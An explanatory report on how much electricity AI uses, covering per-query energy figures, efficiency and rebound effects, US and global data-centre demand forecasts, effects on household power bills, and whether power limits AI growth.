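# AI's electricity demand as a limit on AI and as a climate problem

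## How much electricity AI uses and what efficiency changes

Most of the computer chips used for today's artificial intelligence (AI) models are in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers, with cooling equipment and a high-capacity connection to the electricity grid. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that their electricity demand grew by 17% that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3%.

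As AI's electricity demand grows, technology companies worry that they will not find enough power to keep expanding AI, and climate advocates worry about emissions from the plants that supply it. How serious either problem is depends on how much electricity AI uses, which no company reports in full. People often estimate the total by multiplying the electricity used for one chatbot question by the number of questions, but the result can be several times too high or too low.

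### Energy, power and where the electricity goes

Power is the rate at which energy is used. Engineers state the power of a data centre in gigawatts (GW, one billion watts) and its yearly energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh, one billion kilowatt-hours). One gigawatt drawn all year comes to 8.76 TWh. Few sites draw their maximum all year, because developers usually request much more grid capacity than they use on average. A headline about a "one-gigawatt data centre" therefore gives the site's maximum draw. The energy used by a single chatbot question is easiest to state in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes.

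AI computing consists of training, which produces a model by adjusting its internal parameters over a vast amount of data, and inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 0.31 TWh. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts that at 0.2% of the electricity AI used in 2025. The final training run is only the last step of development, and Epoch's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and on models they never release. Even so, ten development programmes, each using five times as much electricity as the Grok 4 run, would come to about a tenth of AI's 2025 total, so Our World in Data is probably right that inference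 uses most of the electricity.

Data centres use some of their electricity for cooling, power conversion and lighting. The industry measures this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity entering the site divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres, close to the ideal of 1. But computing equipment includes ordinary processors, memory and idle spare machines as well as AI chips. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts the AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) at 50 to 60% of the energy of a hyperscale facility, one of the huge sites that the big cloud companies run. A measurement of the chips alone therefore needs to be roughly doubled to cover the whole facility.

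### All data centres and all AI

The IEA estimates that all data centres together used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about what Germany generates in a year and equal to a steady draw of 55 GW. Most of that ran email, video streaming, online banking and the rest of the internet rather than chatbots.

AI-focused data centres, which companies build mainly to train or run AI models, used about 155 TWh of the total, or 0.5% of the world's electricity. People use this figure for all AI because they lack a better one, but it is only a rough match because companies also run AI in ordinary data centres. Estimates of AI's share depend heavily on the definition used. Koomey and Masanet's *Understanding AI Energy Use* cites an IEA estimate that AI work on specialised servers used about 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024. The IEA's growth rates imply that AI-focused data centres as a whole used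 about 25% that year.

The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly statistical review of world energy, gives a much larger figure of 788 TWh for data centres in 2025, using numbers from the analysts S&P Global. Our World in Data attributes most of the roughly 300 TWh gap between this and the IEA's estimate to cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh and which only S&P counts. The rest seems to come from differences in method. S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how heavily operators use it, so its estimate depends heavily on that assumption. A gigawatt of capacity consumes 7 TWh a year at 80% use and 4.4 TWh at 50%. The IEA builds its estimate from shipments of servers and the power they draw. Neither organisation publishes enough detail for an outsider to settle the difference.

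Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they cluster tightly, so they can be a very large load for the utilities that serve them. They use about 5% of electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster. Ritchie dates Virginia's 25% to 2023 and mentions less certain estimates of up to 40% since then.

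### One query

Google's paper gave the first detailed figure from a major provider: 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Gemini, the company's AI assistant. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had written in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. Epoch AI had calculated about 0.3 Wh from outside the company, and in July 2026 its guide gave 0.6 Wh. The IEA's estimates for agents, AI systems that call the model at each of several steps in a task, range from 1.1 to 50 Wh. These figures differ in which energy uses they include.

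| Figure | Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues | AI chips, host computers, idle spares, cooling and power losses, for a text prompt | Training, outside networks, users' devices, images and video |
| 0.34 Wh | Altman | An "average" ChatGPT query | Unknown: Altman gave no method |
| 0.3 Wh | Epoch AI, 2025 | A typical answer from GPT-4o, calculated from the model's presumed size | Development of the model |
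| 0.6 Wh | Ostrovsky | The reply to a 100-word message to a free chatbot, plus a share of developing the model | Longer inputs, heavy reasoning, agents |
| 1.1 to 50 Wh | IEA, as Ritchie explains it | GPU electricity for an agent task of four to six model calls, without and with reasoning | The rest of the server, cooling, networks |

Epoch's later figure includes development, so the rise from 0.3 to 0.6 Wh does not show that each question came to use twice as much electricity. The IEA's agent figures may be too low for one reason and too high for another. They cover only the chips, so by Ritchie's rule they should be doubled. But they come from the AI Energy Score, a benchmark that Elsworth and colleagues describe as running one request at a time. Commercial providers run many requests at once on the same chips (batching), which uses less electricity per request.

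Batching explains much of the gap between older and newer estimates. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries put a ChatGPT query at about 3 Wh, ten times the later figures. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, all at Microsoft, 2025) simulates large models under realistic loads and finds a median of 0.31 Wh. It concludes that widely cited estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. A few tenths of a watt-hour for an ordinary text question looks solid, because two companies and two groups of modellers reached it using different methods, although Altman gave no evidence for his figure.

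Energy figures per query are a poor guide to AI's total electricity use because most of them describe a typical query. If nine requests use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth uses 10 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh. Multiplying the median by ten gives 2 Wh, but the real total is 11.8 Wh. Only the mean multiplied by the number of requests gives the total, and a few heavy requests pull the mean far above the median.

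Google's "median" energy per Gemini prompt is the average for a single model. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model that serves Gemini, rank the models by that average, and report the figure for the model that handles the middle prompt. An energy-intensive reasoning model that served a tenth of all prompts could use ten times as much energy without changing the published figure. They justify the method by saying that small groups of prompts "consume a disproportionate amount of energy" and would distort a picture of typical use. That is a fair reason if the aim is to tell one user about one question, but an estimate of Google's total consumption must include the energy-intensive prompts.

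The climate analyst Ketan Joshi made this complaint in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, published the same week as the paper. Joshi argues that Google could easily have published the mean, range and skew, along with figures for images and video, which it is plainly able to measure. Joshi's larger objection is to counting electricity by the query at all, because this draws attention to individual users' habits while the company's total electricity use climbs, and Google now generates AI text above many search results whether or not anyone asked for it. Joshi goes too far in suggesting that any statistical summary must mislead, since a mean and a count of prompts, neither of which Google published, would give the total electricity those prompts used.

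Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four plausible designs of large model. The median request used 0.297 Wh, in line with the company figures, but the mean was 0.797 Wh. The heaviest tenth of requests used 58% of the electricity, and an average deep problem-solving request used about 20 times as much as an average chat. Agents add a second error, because they turn one visible prompt into several hidden calls to the model. In this simulation, a university that multiplied a typical figure by the number of prompts its students and staff typed would underestimate its current use by a factor of 3.4. Garland and Heneghan chose the mix of requests as an illustration, and a different mix would change all these ratios. It is still safe to conclude that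 typical figures underestimate total use, and the Microsoft simulation supports this. At its median, a billion queries a day would need 0.31 GWh (a gigawatt-hour is a thousandth of a TWh). Oviedo and colleagues get 0.7 GWh, mostly because of the long tail of heavy queries and partly because they add an allowance for spare capacity and networks. If one query in ten is a long reasoning task, the total rises to 1.7 GWh.

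Chat appears to account for only a small share of AI's electricity use, even under generous assumptions. Ritchie works through an IEA calculation that assumes ten billion text queries a day, four times the number reported for ChatGPT, at 1 Wh each. That comes to 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used. Ritchie suggests the rest may go to training, video generation, business software and the AI built into search, advertising, translation and social media feeds, among other uses. The companies know the breakdown but do not publish it. The IEA's total does not depend on this breakdown, because it is based on counting servers.

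### What efficiency did in the 2010s

People were worried about computing's electricity use long before chatbots. In 1999 the analysts Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that the digital economy might use half of the grid's power within a decade. Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues recalculated the internet figure from equipment counts and measured power draw, and found it was about eight times too high. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, David Mytton recalls reviewing 258 later estimates of data-centre energy, from publications between 2007 and 2021, and finding only two sources reliable.

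Data centres' electricity use did roughly double between 2000 and 2005, according to Koomey and Eric Masanet, and the industry responded by working to improve efficiency. Optimists' main evidence is a 2020 paper in *Science*, in which Masanet, Koomey and three co-authors estimated that the world's data centres did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 on only 6% more electricity. Companies had moved their work out of half-empty server rooms into large cloud facilities, packed several virtual servers onto each machine, and cut the overhead for cooling.

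Mytton argues that AI companies cannot repeat the gain from leaving wasteful server rooms, because they start out in efficient hyperscale sites. The IEA's series fits this argument, with data-centre use rising from about 270 TWh in 2020 to 485 TWh in 2025.

Yet a shortage of efficiency gains does not explain that rise well. The 2020 estimate implies that energy per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year in the 2010s. The IEA now estimates that energy per AI task is falling by 90% a year or more, and Elsworth and colleagues report a 33-fold drop in energy for the median Gemini prompt in the year to May 2025, mostly from better models. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 estimate covers every server in the world while Google's figure covers only the median prompt, and part of Google's drop may reflect a switch of ordinary questions to smaller models. But the difference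 is so large that demand must be the main thing that changed.

Koomey and Masanet, who did as much as anyone to establish the optimistic history of efficiency, see vast room for further gains because current technology is far from the physical limits of computing. But they write that nobody yet knows how much of the growth in AI use those gains will offset, and they call for scenarios instead of single forecasts.

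### Cheaper AI and the Jevons paradox

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of R1's base model cost under $6 million. Shares in chip makers and power companies fell sharply because investors reasoned that cheap AI would need fewer chips and less electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, drew the opposite conclusion and posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" The economist William Stanley Jevons had observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The extra use that an efficiency gain causes is called the rebound effect. It is called the Jevons paradox when the extra use exceeds the saving, so that total consumption rises.

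Total energy is the number of tasks times the energy per task. A task here is a unit of work of constant difficulty, so one agent job may count as hundreds of tasks. The IEA reports that energy per task fell at least tenfold in a year while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. With a tenfold fall, the number of tasks must have grown fifteenfold (1.5 ÷ 0.1). The IEA also reports that the major providers' active users tripled over the past year, so the average user would be asking for about five times as much work as before, through either more questions or harder ones.

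None of this shows that efficiency caused the growth. That depends on how many tasks people would have run without the efficiency gain. If the number would have stayed flat, electricity use would have stayed flat too, so efficiency caused the whole 50% rise, as in the Jevons paradox. If the number would have tripled anyway, because the models improved and more people found uses for them, electricity use would have tripled at the old energy per task. It rose by half, so efficiency cut consumption to half of what it would have been. Even in this case, there is a rebound. Tripled use at a tenth of the energy per task would have reduced total consumption to 0.3 times its old level, but extra use raised it to 1.5 times, cancelling 44% of the saving.

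Efficiency held electricity use down only if AI use would have grown by more than 50% without any efficiency gain. That much growth seems likely, given how fast the models improved. But free chatbots exist partly because answers became cheap, and at ten times the cost per answer, providers might not have been able to serve three times as many users.

Koomey and Masanet reject the Jevons explanation outright, arguing that demand is growing faster than efficiency because a new technology is spreading, not because efficiency has improved. The distinction is right, but they don't estimate how much demand would have grown anyway, and one of their own observations weakens their case. They note that AI researchers often used efficiency gains to train bigger models, and so used more electricity. That is a rebound effect among developers rather than consumers. Ostrovsky describes the same loop, in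 which larger models use up the savings and their better performance attracts more customers. Mytton argues that cheaper inference will raise total use if demand is elastic. The condition for electricity use to rise is stricter, because the number of tasks has to grow by a larger factor than the energy per task falls.

Electricity is a small part of what AI costs, so savings on power bills can hardly cause a rebound. Efficiency has a stronger effect by freeing chips, since a model that needs a tenth of the computing leaves nine-tenths of the hardware available for other work. During the recent boom, companies bought all the AI chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, could produce. While chips are that scarce, the number installed largely determines electricity use, and greater efficiency lets the same machines do more work. Over a longer period, efficiency also affects how many chips are worth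 buying. The investors who sold in January 2025 expected it to reduce that number, but the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion that year, and the IEA expects a further 75% increase in 2026. Nadella's prediction of soaring use has held up well, but the figures would be the same if the companies had been going to build regardless of efficiency.

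## Forecasts of data-centre demand and who pays when they are wrong

Technology companies order AI chips up to two years ahead, but utilities often need much longer to build a power plant or a transmission line, so they have to rely on forecasts of how much electricity data centres will use. Projections of consumption estimate how many terawatt-hours data centres will use in a year. News reports often treat the total of requested connections, in gigawatts, as a forecast too, but it is the maximum power that developers have asked to be able to draw. Many of their projects will never be built, and the rest will seldom draw their maximum.

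### Counting servers

The most detailed projections for the United States come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), where Koomey once corrected the claims about the internet's electricity use. Its researchers count equipment instead of projects. As Shehabi, Smith and colleagues explain in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), this avoids the overestimates that come from counting projects whose developers have not yet chosen a power provider. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, updated the forecast in June 2026 using the same five steps:

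1. Take the number of servers and AI chips shipped each year from the market analysts IDC, who expect AI chip shipments to rise from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.
2. Add each year's shipments to the installed stock and subtract the machines that retire, which AI servers do after five years. The stock of AI servers grows from about 4 million in 2024 to nearly 19 million in 2030.
3. Estimate the average power of each type of server from what it draws when busy, what it draws when idle, and how heavily operators use it.
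4. Multiply the stock by the average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year, and add storage and networking equipment.
5. Multiply the result by the PUE to cover cooling and power losses. The national average PUE falls from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030.

The 2024 report gave a range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. The update estimates 464 TWh for 2028 and 649 TWh for 2030. The 2030 figure would be 11.8% of US electricity and more than three times the 192 TWh that US data centres used in 2024. It ranges from 521 TWh if every uncertain assumption turns out low to 843 TWh if every one turns out high.

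Changing the number of chips or their lifetime has a moderate effect. The 2030 total falls to 578 TWh with 15% fewer AI chips, and to 590 TWh if AI servers last four years instead of five. The assumptions about inference matter most. Companies install enough inference servers for the busiest hours, so many of them are lightly used for much of the day. Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers run at an average of 20% of capacity in 2030, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power. Raising both figures to 30% increases the total to 782 TWh.

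For example, suppose a server draws 8 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle. If it is busy 20% of the time, it averages 3.2 kilowatts and uses half of its electricity while idle. If it is instead busy 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, it averages 4.5 kilowatts, or 41% more.

Nobody has good public data on these assumptions. The 20% idle figure comes from laboratory measurements, and a hardware architect at a chip maker confirmed it. Other industry experts told the laboratory that idle power could reach 50% in commercial use, because operators keep servers in a more active state to answer quickly. Even the top of the 521 to 843 TWh range is based on idle power of only 30%, so the true figure could be above 843 TWh.

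The 649 TWh figure may also be too high. The forecast assigns all the world's custom AI chips, such as Google's, to the United States, because there are no data on how many go elsewhere. It also doesn't account for any shortage of grid power. The chip forecasts are unreliable beyond the two years or so that orders cover, and IDC has cut some of its 2030 shipment numbers by as much as half since the earlier report, although it now expects each chip to be larger and more expensive. The figure is therefore best read as the electricity the expected chips would use if companies could get enough power to run them all.

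The grid connection capacity needed to supply this consumption can be double the average power draw. Data centres that consume 649 TWh a year draw 74 GW on average (649 ÷ 8.76). Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use about 50% of their grid connection capacity, because operators keep spare capacity for backup and maintenance. At 50% use, the data centres would need 148 GW of connections. The 50% is a rough estimate, and at 70% use the same consumption would need only 106 GW.

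### Why the forecasts disagree

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, projects that data centres worldwide will use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. It also gives three alternative cases for 2035. Consumption exceeds 1,700 TWh in the Lift-Off case, where companies adopt AI faster and build data centres with fewer delays. It reaches 970 TWh in the High Efficiency case, where greater efficiency limits demand, and around 700 TWh in the Headwinds case, where adoption is slow and there are local bottlenecks. In April 2026 the IEA raised its central projection for 2030 slightly, to 950 TWh. It judges that bottlenecks have made very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but sees more potential for it afterwards.

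Smith and colleagues cite a forecast that US data centres will use about 390 to 800 TWh of electricity in 2030. It comes from the 2026 edition of *Powering Intelligence*, by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund. The research firm BloombergNEF expects data centres to use 12% of US electricity in 2030 and 20% in 2035, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035*.

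| Forecast | Area and year | Data-centre demand |
|---|---|---|
| Shehabi and colleagues | US, 2028 | 325–580 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues | US, 2030 | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| EPRI, 2026 | US, 2030 | about 390–800 TWh |
| IEA, 2025 | US, 2030 | about 430 TWh |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | US, 2035 | 20% of electricity; 194 GW |
| IEA, April 2026 | World, 2030 | 950 TWh |

The IEA and LBNL projections of US data-centre electricity use in 2030 differ by more than 200 TWh. This is almost entirely because they project different growth, since the IEA's growth figures imply that US data centres used about 185 TWh in 2024, close to LBNL's 192 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to chip shipments, because the IEA made its projection in early 2025 and they had data from the end of that year. The IEA also allows for supply constraints.

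LBNL's forecast for the United States is hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast for the world. If US data centres use 649 TWh in 2030 and the world total is 950 TWh, only about 300 TWh is left for every other country. Data centres outside the United States already used about 250 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects China alone to add 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Either LBNL's figure is too high or the IEA's is too low.

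Forecasts can change quickly. BloombergNEF's 194 GW is 83% higher than its forecast of seven months earlier. The figure is almost certainly a measure of capacity rather than average demand. If data centres drew 194 GW on average and that made up a fifth of US electricity, the country would need about 8,500 TWh a year, roughly double its 2024 use.

### Speculative load and the incentive to build

Utilities face a harder problem than national forecasters because they need to know which data centres will be built in their own territory. Some of the power developers request is speculative load, either for data centres that may never be built or for one project requested in several places. A developer who wants one 1 GW site may apply to three utilities and take the first offer, so the three utilities together record 3 GW. If the finished site uses half its connection on average, it draws 0.5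 GW, a sixth of the recorded total.

Most requests are confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell how much is speculative. The IEA expects that many projects will not go ahead, and it found from satellite tracking that only about a fifth of planned US projects with their own gas plants had started clearing land or building. There is more direct evidence from Ohio, where the state regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in 2025. Under it, new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The total requested from AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the developers who withdrew may have had real projects and found the terms too expensive, but their requests were still not a sound basis for building a power plant.

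Utilities have a reason to believe high forecasts. Regulators usually let a utility recover the cost of what it builds from its customers and earn a return on the money its shareholders put in. If the allowed return is 10%, a billion dollars of shareholders' money in new lines and substations earns $100 million a year. Stop Greed, Build Green's *The Black Box of Utility Capital Expenditure* (2026) argues that utilities are profiting from the AI expansion in this way and leaving customers with the cost. Regulators can limit the incentive by refusing to let a utility charge for unnecessary investment. But a utility that builds too little risks shortages and will be blamed for them, which also pushes it to build.

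### How a forecast reaches household bills

In some regions, households start paying for a data centre before it is built. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in more than a dozen mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, including Virginia, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. It uses its own forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, points out that under such rules projected AI demand can raise bills immediately. In other regions, generators are paid only for the electricity they deliver.

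A higher forecast can raise capacity prices sharply because nobody can build a power plant in time for the auction, and customers still pay for the capacity if the forecast later proves too high. In PJM's 2024 auction, prices rose by about 800%, partly because of data centres. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports a watchdog's estimate that PJM's 65 million consumers will pay $16.6 billion up to 2027 to secure supplies for data centres. That is about $255 a person, although businesses will pay part of it. According to Fortune (2026), PJM projected in July 2026 that consumers' costs would rise by $6.3 billion over the following three years, mostly because of data centres. The two estimates do not contradict each other, because the watchdog's is a total and PJM's is an increase over different years.

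Bills also depend on the cost of power lines and, in states where utilities own power plants, the cost of those plants. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh a year, so the price of each kilowatt-hour must include 10 cents to cover them. It then expects a new data centre to use 1 TWh a year.

| What happens | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| The existing grid has room for the data centre | 9.1 cents |
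| The utility spends $200 million a year on new plants and lines | 10.9 cents |
| It spends the $200 million, but the data centre uses half as much as expected | 11.4 cents |
| It spends the $200 million, and nobody builds the data centre | 12 cents |

So a data centre can lower everyone's bills if the grid has spare capacity, but households fare worst when a utility builds for a customer who never arrives. Special tariffs for large users, like the one in Ohio, are meant to prevent this. If the developer signs a contract to pay the $200 million a year whatever happens, other customers' fixed cost stays at 10 cents. But such a contract does not protect them when extra demand raises the price everyone pays in a capacity auction.

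### What data centres have done to prices so far

In 2025 researchers at LBNL and the consultancy Brattle found that US states with faster growth in electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to have lower retail prices, after inflation. This is consistent with a grid that has spare capacity. But it is weak evidence about the next few years, because large users may choose states where power is already getting cheaper, and the data end before the results of PJM's 2024 auction reached customers in June 2025. Fortune also warns that the pattern may not last.

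In a working paper using data up to 2025, Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimated what prices would have been without the new sites. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, reports that data centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices, about 4% of the total increase since 2020. For a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, that is $1.70 a month. Data centres added $5.40 per megawatt-hour to industrial prices, or 15% of the increase for those customers.

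The increases came with colocation centres, which rent space to other companies. The researchers found no clear effect from the big technology companies' own sites. Effects on households were smaller where the utility was used to serving large industrial customers and already made heavy use of its grid. Netessine held a part-time research role at Amazon until April 2026, but the researchers received no research funding from the companies they discuss.

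Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated in *Nature Energy* in November 2026 that the growth of data centres on four US grids led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 (reported in Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Data centres paid $3.12 billion of that, or 38%, which left $5.13 billion for other customers. Lower-income and rural households bore the heaviest burden. The study also found that data centres raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up only 30 to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6 to 10% to the bill if the utility passed it on in full.

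The Cornell and Harvard–Pennsylvania results are compatible, because the average increase over 42 utilities can be small even if a few places see large ones. Brookings likewise notes that national price data can hide larger changes at individual utilities. Cornell's 38% also depends on which lines and substations it assumes utilities would not have built without data centres, and one year's payments may not match what data centres pay over the decades that a line lasts. The studies suggest that data centres caused only a small part of the rise in US household electricity prices up to 2025. The risk is greatest where supply is already short, and PJM's auction results show that costs there can rise quickly.

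### Who should pay

Ratepayer advocates argue that households should not pay for infrastructure that mainly serves some of the world's richest companies. According to Common Dreams, the consumer group Public Citizen reports that customers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission to connect data centres. It also reports that residents' electricity costs have risen by more than 250% in five years in some areas with many data centres. That claim is misleading if it refers to household bills. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University gives a similar figure, 267%, for wholesale prices, which the pandemic had pushed unusually low five years earlier. The advocates' complaint about secrecy is better supported. The Columbia centre notes that opaque rate-setting makes it hard to judge whether households are paying more than their fair share.

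Utilities reply that large customers help pay for a grid that everyone uses. The technology companies agree, and Amazon cites a study by the consultancy E3, which found that a typical 100-megawatt Amazon data centre paid $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve, or about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour at full draw. E3's finding could be true even if Cornell's estimate is right, because a data centre can cover its own utility's costs while customers across the region share the cost of new long-distance lines and higher capacity prices. ITIF argues that market rules are the real source of the problem, because similar growth in demand has raised bills in some regions and not in others. That is a good argument for changing the rules, but households in PJM will pay the higher price until the rules change.

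Politicians of both US parties now say that data centres should cover their own costs. In July 2026 the White House extended a Ratepayer Protection Pledge to governors, utilities and data-centre developers. Under the pledge, which is voluntary, large operators are expected to fund the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need. HEC Paris, a business school, reports that the pledge covers 80% of the electricity delivered to US homes and businesses. The same month, a House of Representatives committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider ways of making data centres pay, though regulators could still decide against it.

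## Whether electricity limits the growth of AI

Executives and politicians often call electricity AI's "bottleneck", but sometimes they mean that power has become more expensive, and sometimes that a project will open two years late. Such delays can happen even when technology companies agree to pay for their own power supply. Calling electricity a binding constraint is a stronger claim, because it means that more power alone would lead to more AI computing now. One test is whether companies would install more chips and run more AI if they had an extra gigawatt of power ready to use. If they would, power is the binding constraint, but if they have no chips to install, the constraint is chips.

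Whether electricity limits the growth of AI depends on the area considered. Suppose a company has chips and a finished building in Virginia but no grid connection. Lack of power limits computing at that site. If the company moves the chips to a site in Texas that has power, the shortage changes where the computing happens but doesn't reduce the national total.

### The largest training runs

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether the computing used for the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2e29 operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros), 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 probably took. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

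| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, for linked data centres across the US | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| AI chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Steps that chips must do one after another | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2e29 operations was probably feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. To estimate the power needed, Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 operations is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what the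 Llama run used, or 6 gigawatts.

A year later Epoch AI worked with EPRI, the utilities' research institute, on EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which forecasts that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. The range extends so far above 6 GW partly because Epoch no longer expected runs to get much longer, since developers want to try new ideas quickly. A shorter run needs more power to do the same computing. The report forecasts demand, and Epoch warned that it had not modelled in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

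In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* It concluded that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. This is compatible with the 2024 report, because power can be the first limit companies reach and still be a long way off. Ostrovsky supports the same view on the grounds that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too.

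### What power costs compared with chips

At $80 per megawatt-hour, using one gigawatt of electricity for a year costs about $700 million. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) puts the servers for a 10 GW cluster at about $150 billion and the buildings at $90 billion, for a total of $24 billion per gigawatt. The cost per gigawatt may be higher in 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide that year. If that spending doubles the roughly 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, each new gigawatt costs about $33 billion.

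Servers cost $3 billion a year per gigawatt when spread over five years, and electricity adds $0.7 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly total from $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion, or 19%. That would hurt a company with thin profits but would not stop one that expects AI revenue to multiply.

The electricity bill understates the cost of building a new supply. In a 2024 report, Epoch projected that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. For $15 billion of servers, that would be up to $6 billion. Companies might still pay it to avoid waiting, since the servers would lose about $3 billion of their value if they sat unused for a year, as much as four years of electricity would cost. The premise about cost therefore holds up well, but it is less clear whether a company that is willing to pay can get power sooner.

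### Whether money can buy time

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing. There is plenty of evidence of delay. US power projects that started operating in 2025 had requested a grid connection a median of five years earlier, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that the wait for transformers has grown from 24–30 months to four or five years, and that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60% of projects will miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers want.

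Arshad cites a popular statistic from the insurance broker Howden that power to US data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. These rates make the mismatch look worse than it has been, because data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% on that share is about 1% of grid capacity, half of what the grid adds in a year. If data centres reach 12% of the total in 2030, the same growth rate would take more than the grid's whole yearly increase at its old pace.

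Developers try to avoid the wait with on-site generation, mostly from gas. Ostrovsky's example is xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. This is harder at a larger scale. The power demand of AI servers can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, and a site without a grid connection has no outside supply if its generators break down. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that reliable on-site gas supply requires building 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs.

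Getting turbines for the extra generating capacity is a bigger problem than paying for it, because orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for US data centres, which could reliably supply only 28 to 36 GW of demand. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030. It doubts that on-site gas is clearly a faster way to power data centres at scale, and says most operators would rather connect to the grid.

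Some companies can therefore avoid part of the delay by spending more. The remaining delay matters more than some people think because the industry is growing so fast. If a company's computing capacity doubles every year, a one-year delay to all its projects leaves it with half as much capacity on any given date as it would otherwise have had.

### Power against chips

Companies would also have to get the chips. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, to last until at least the end of 2027, and more electricity would not relieve it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a lack of demand is not the limit either.

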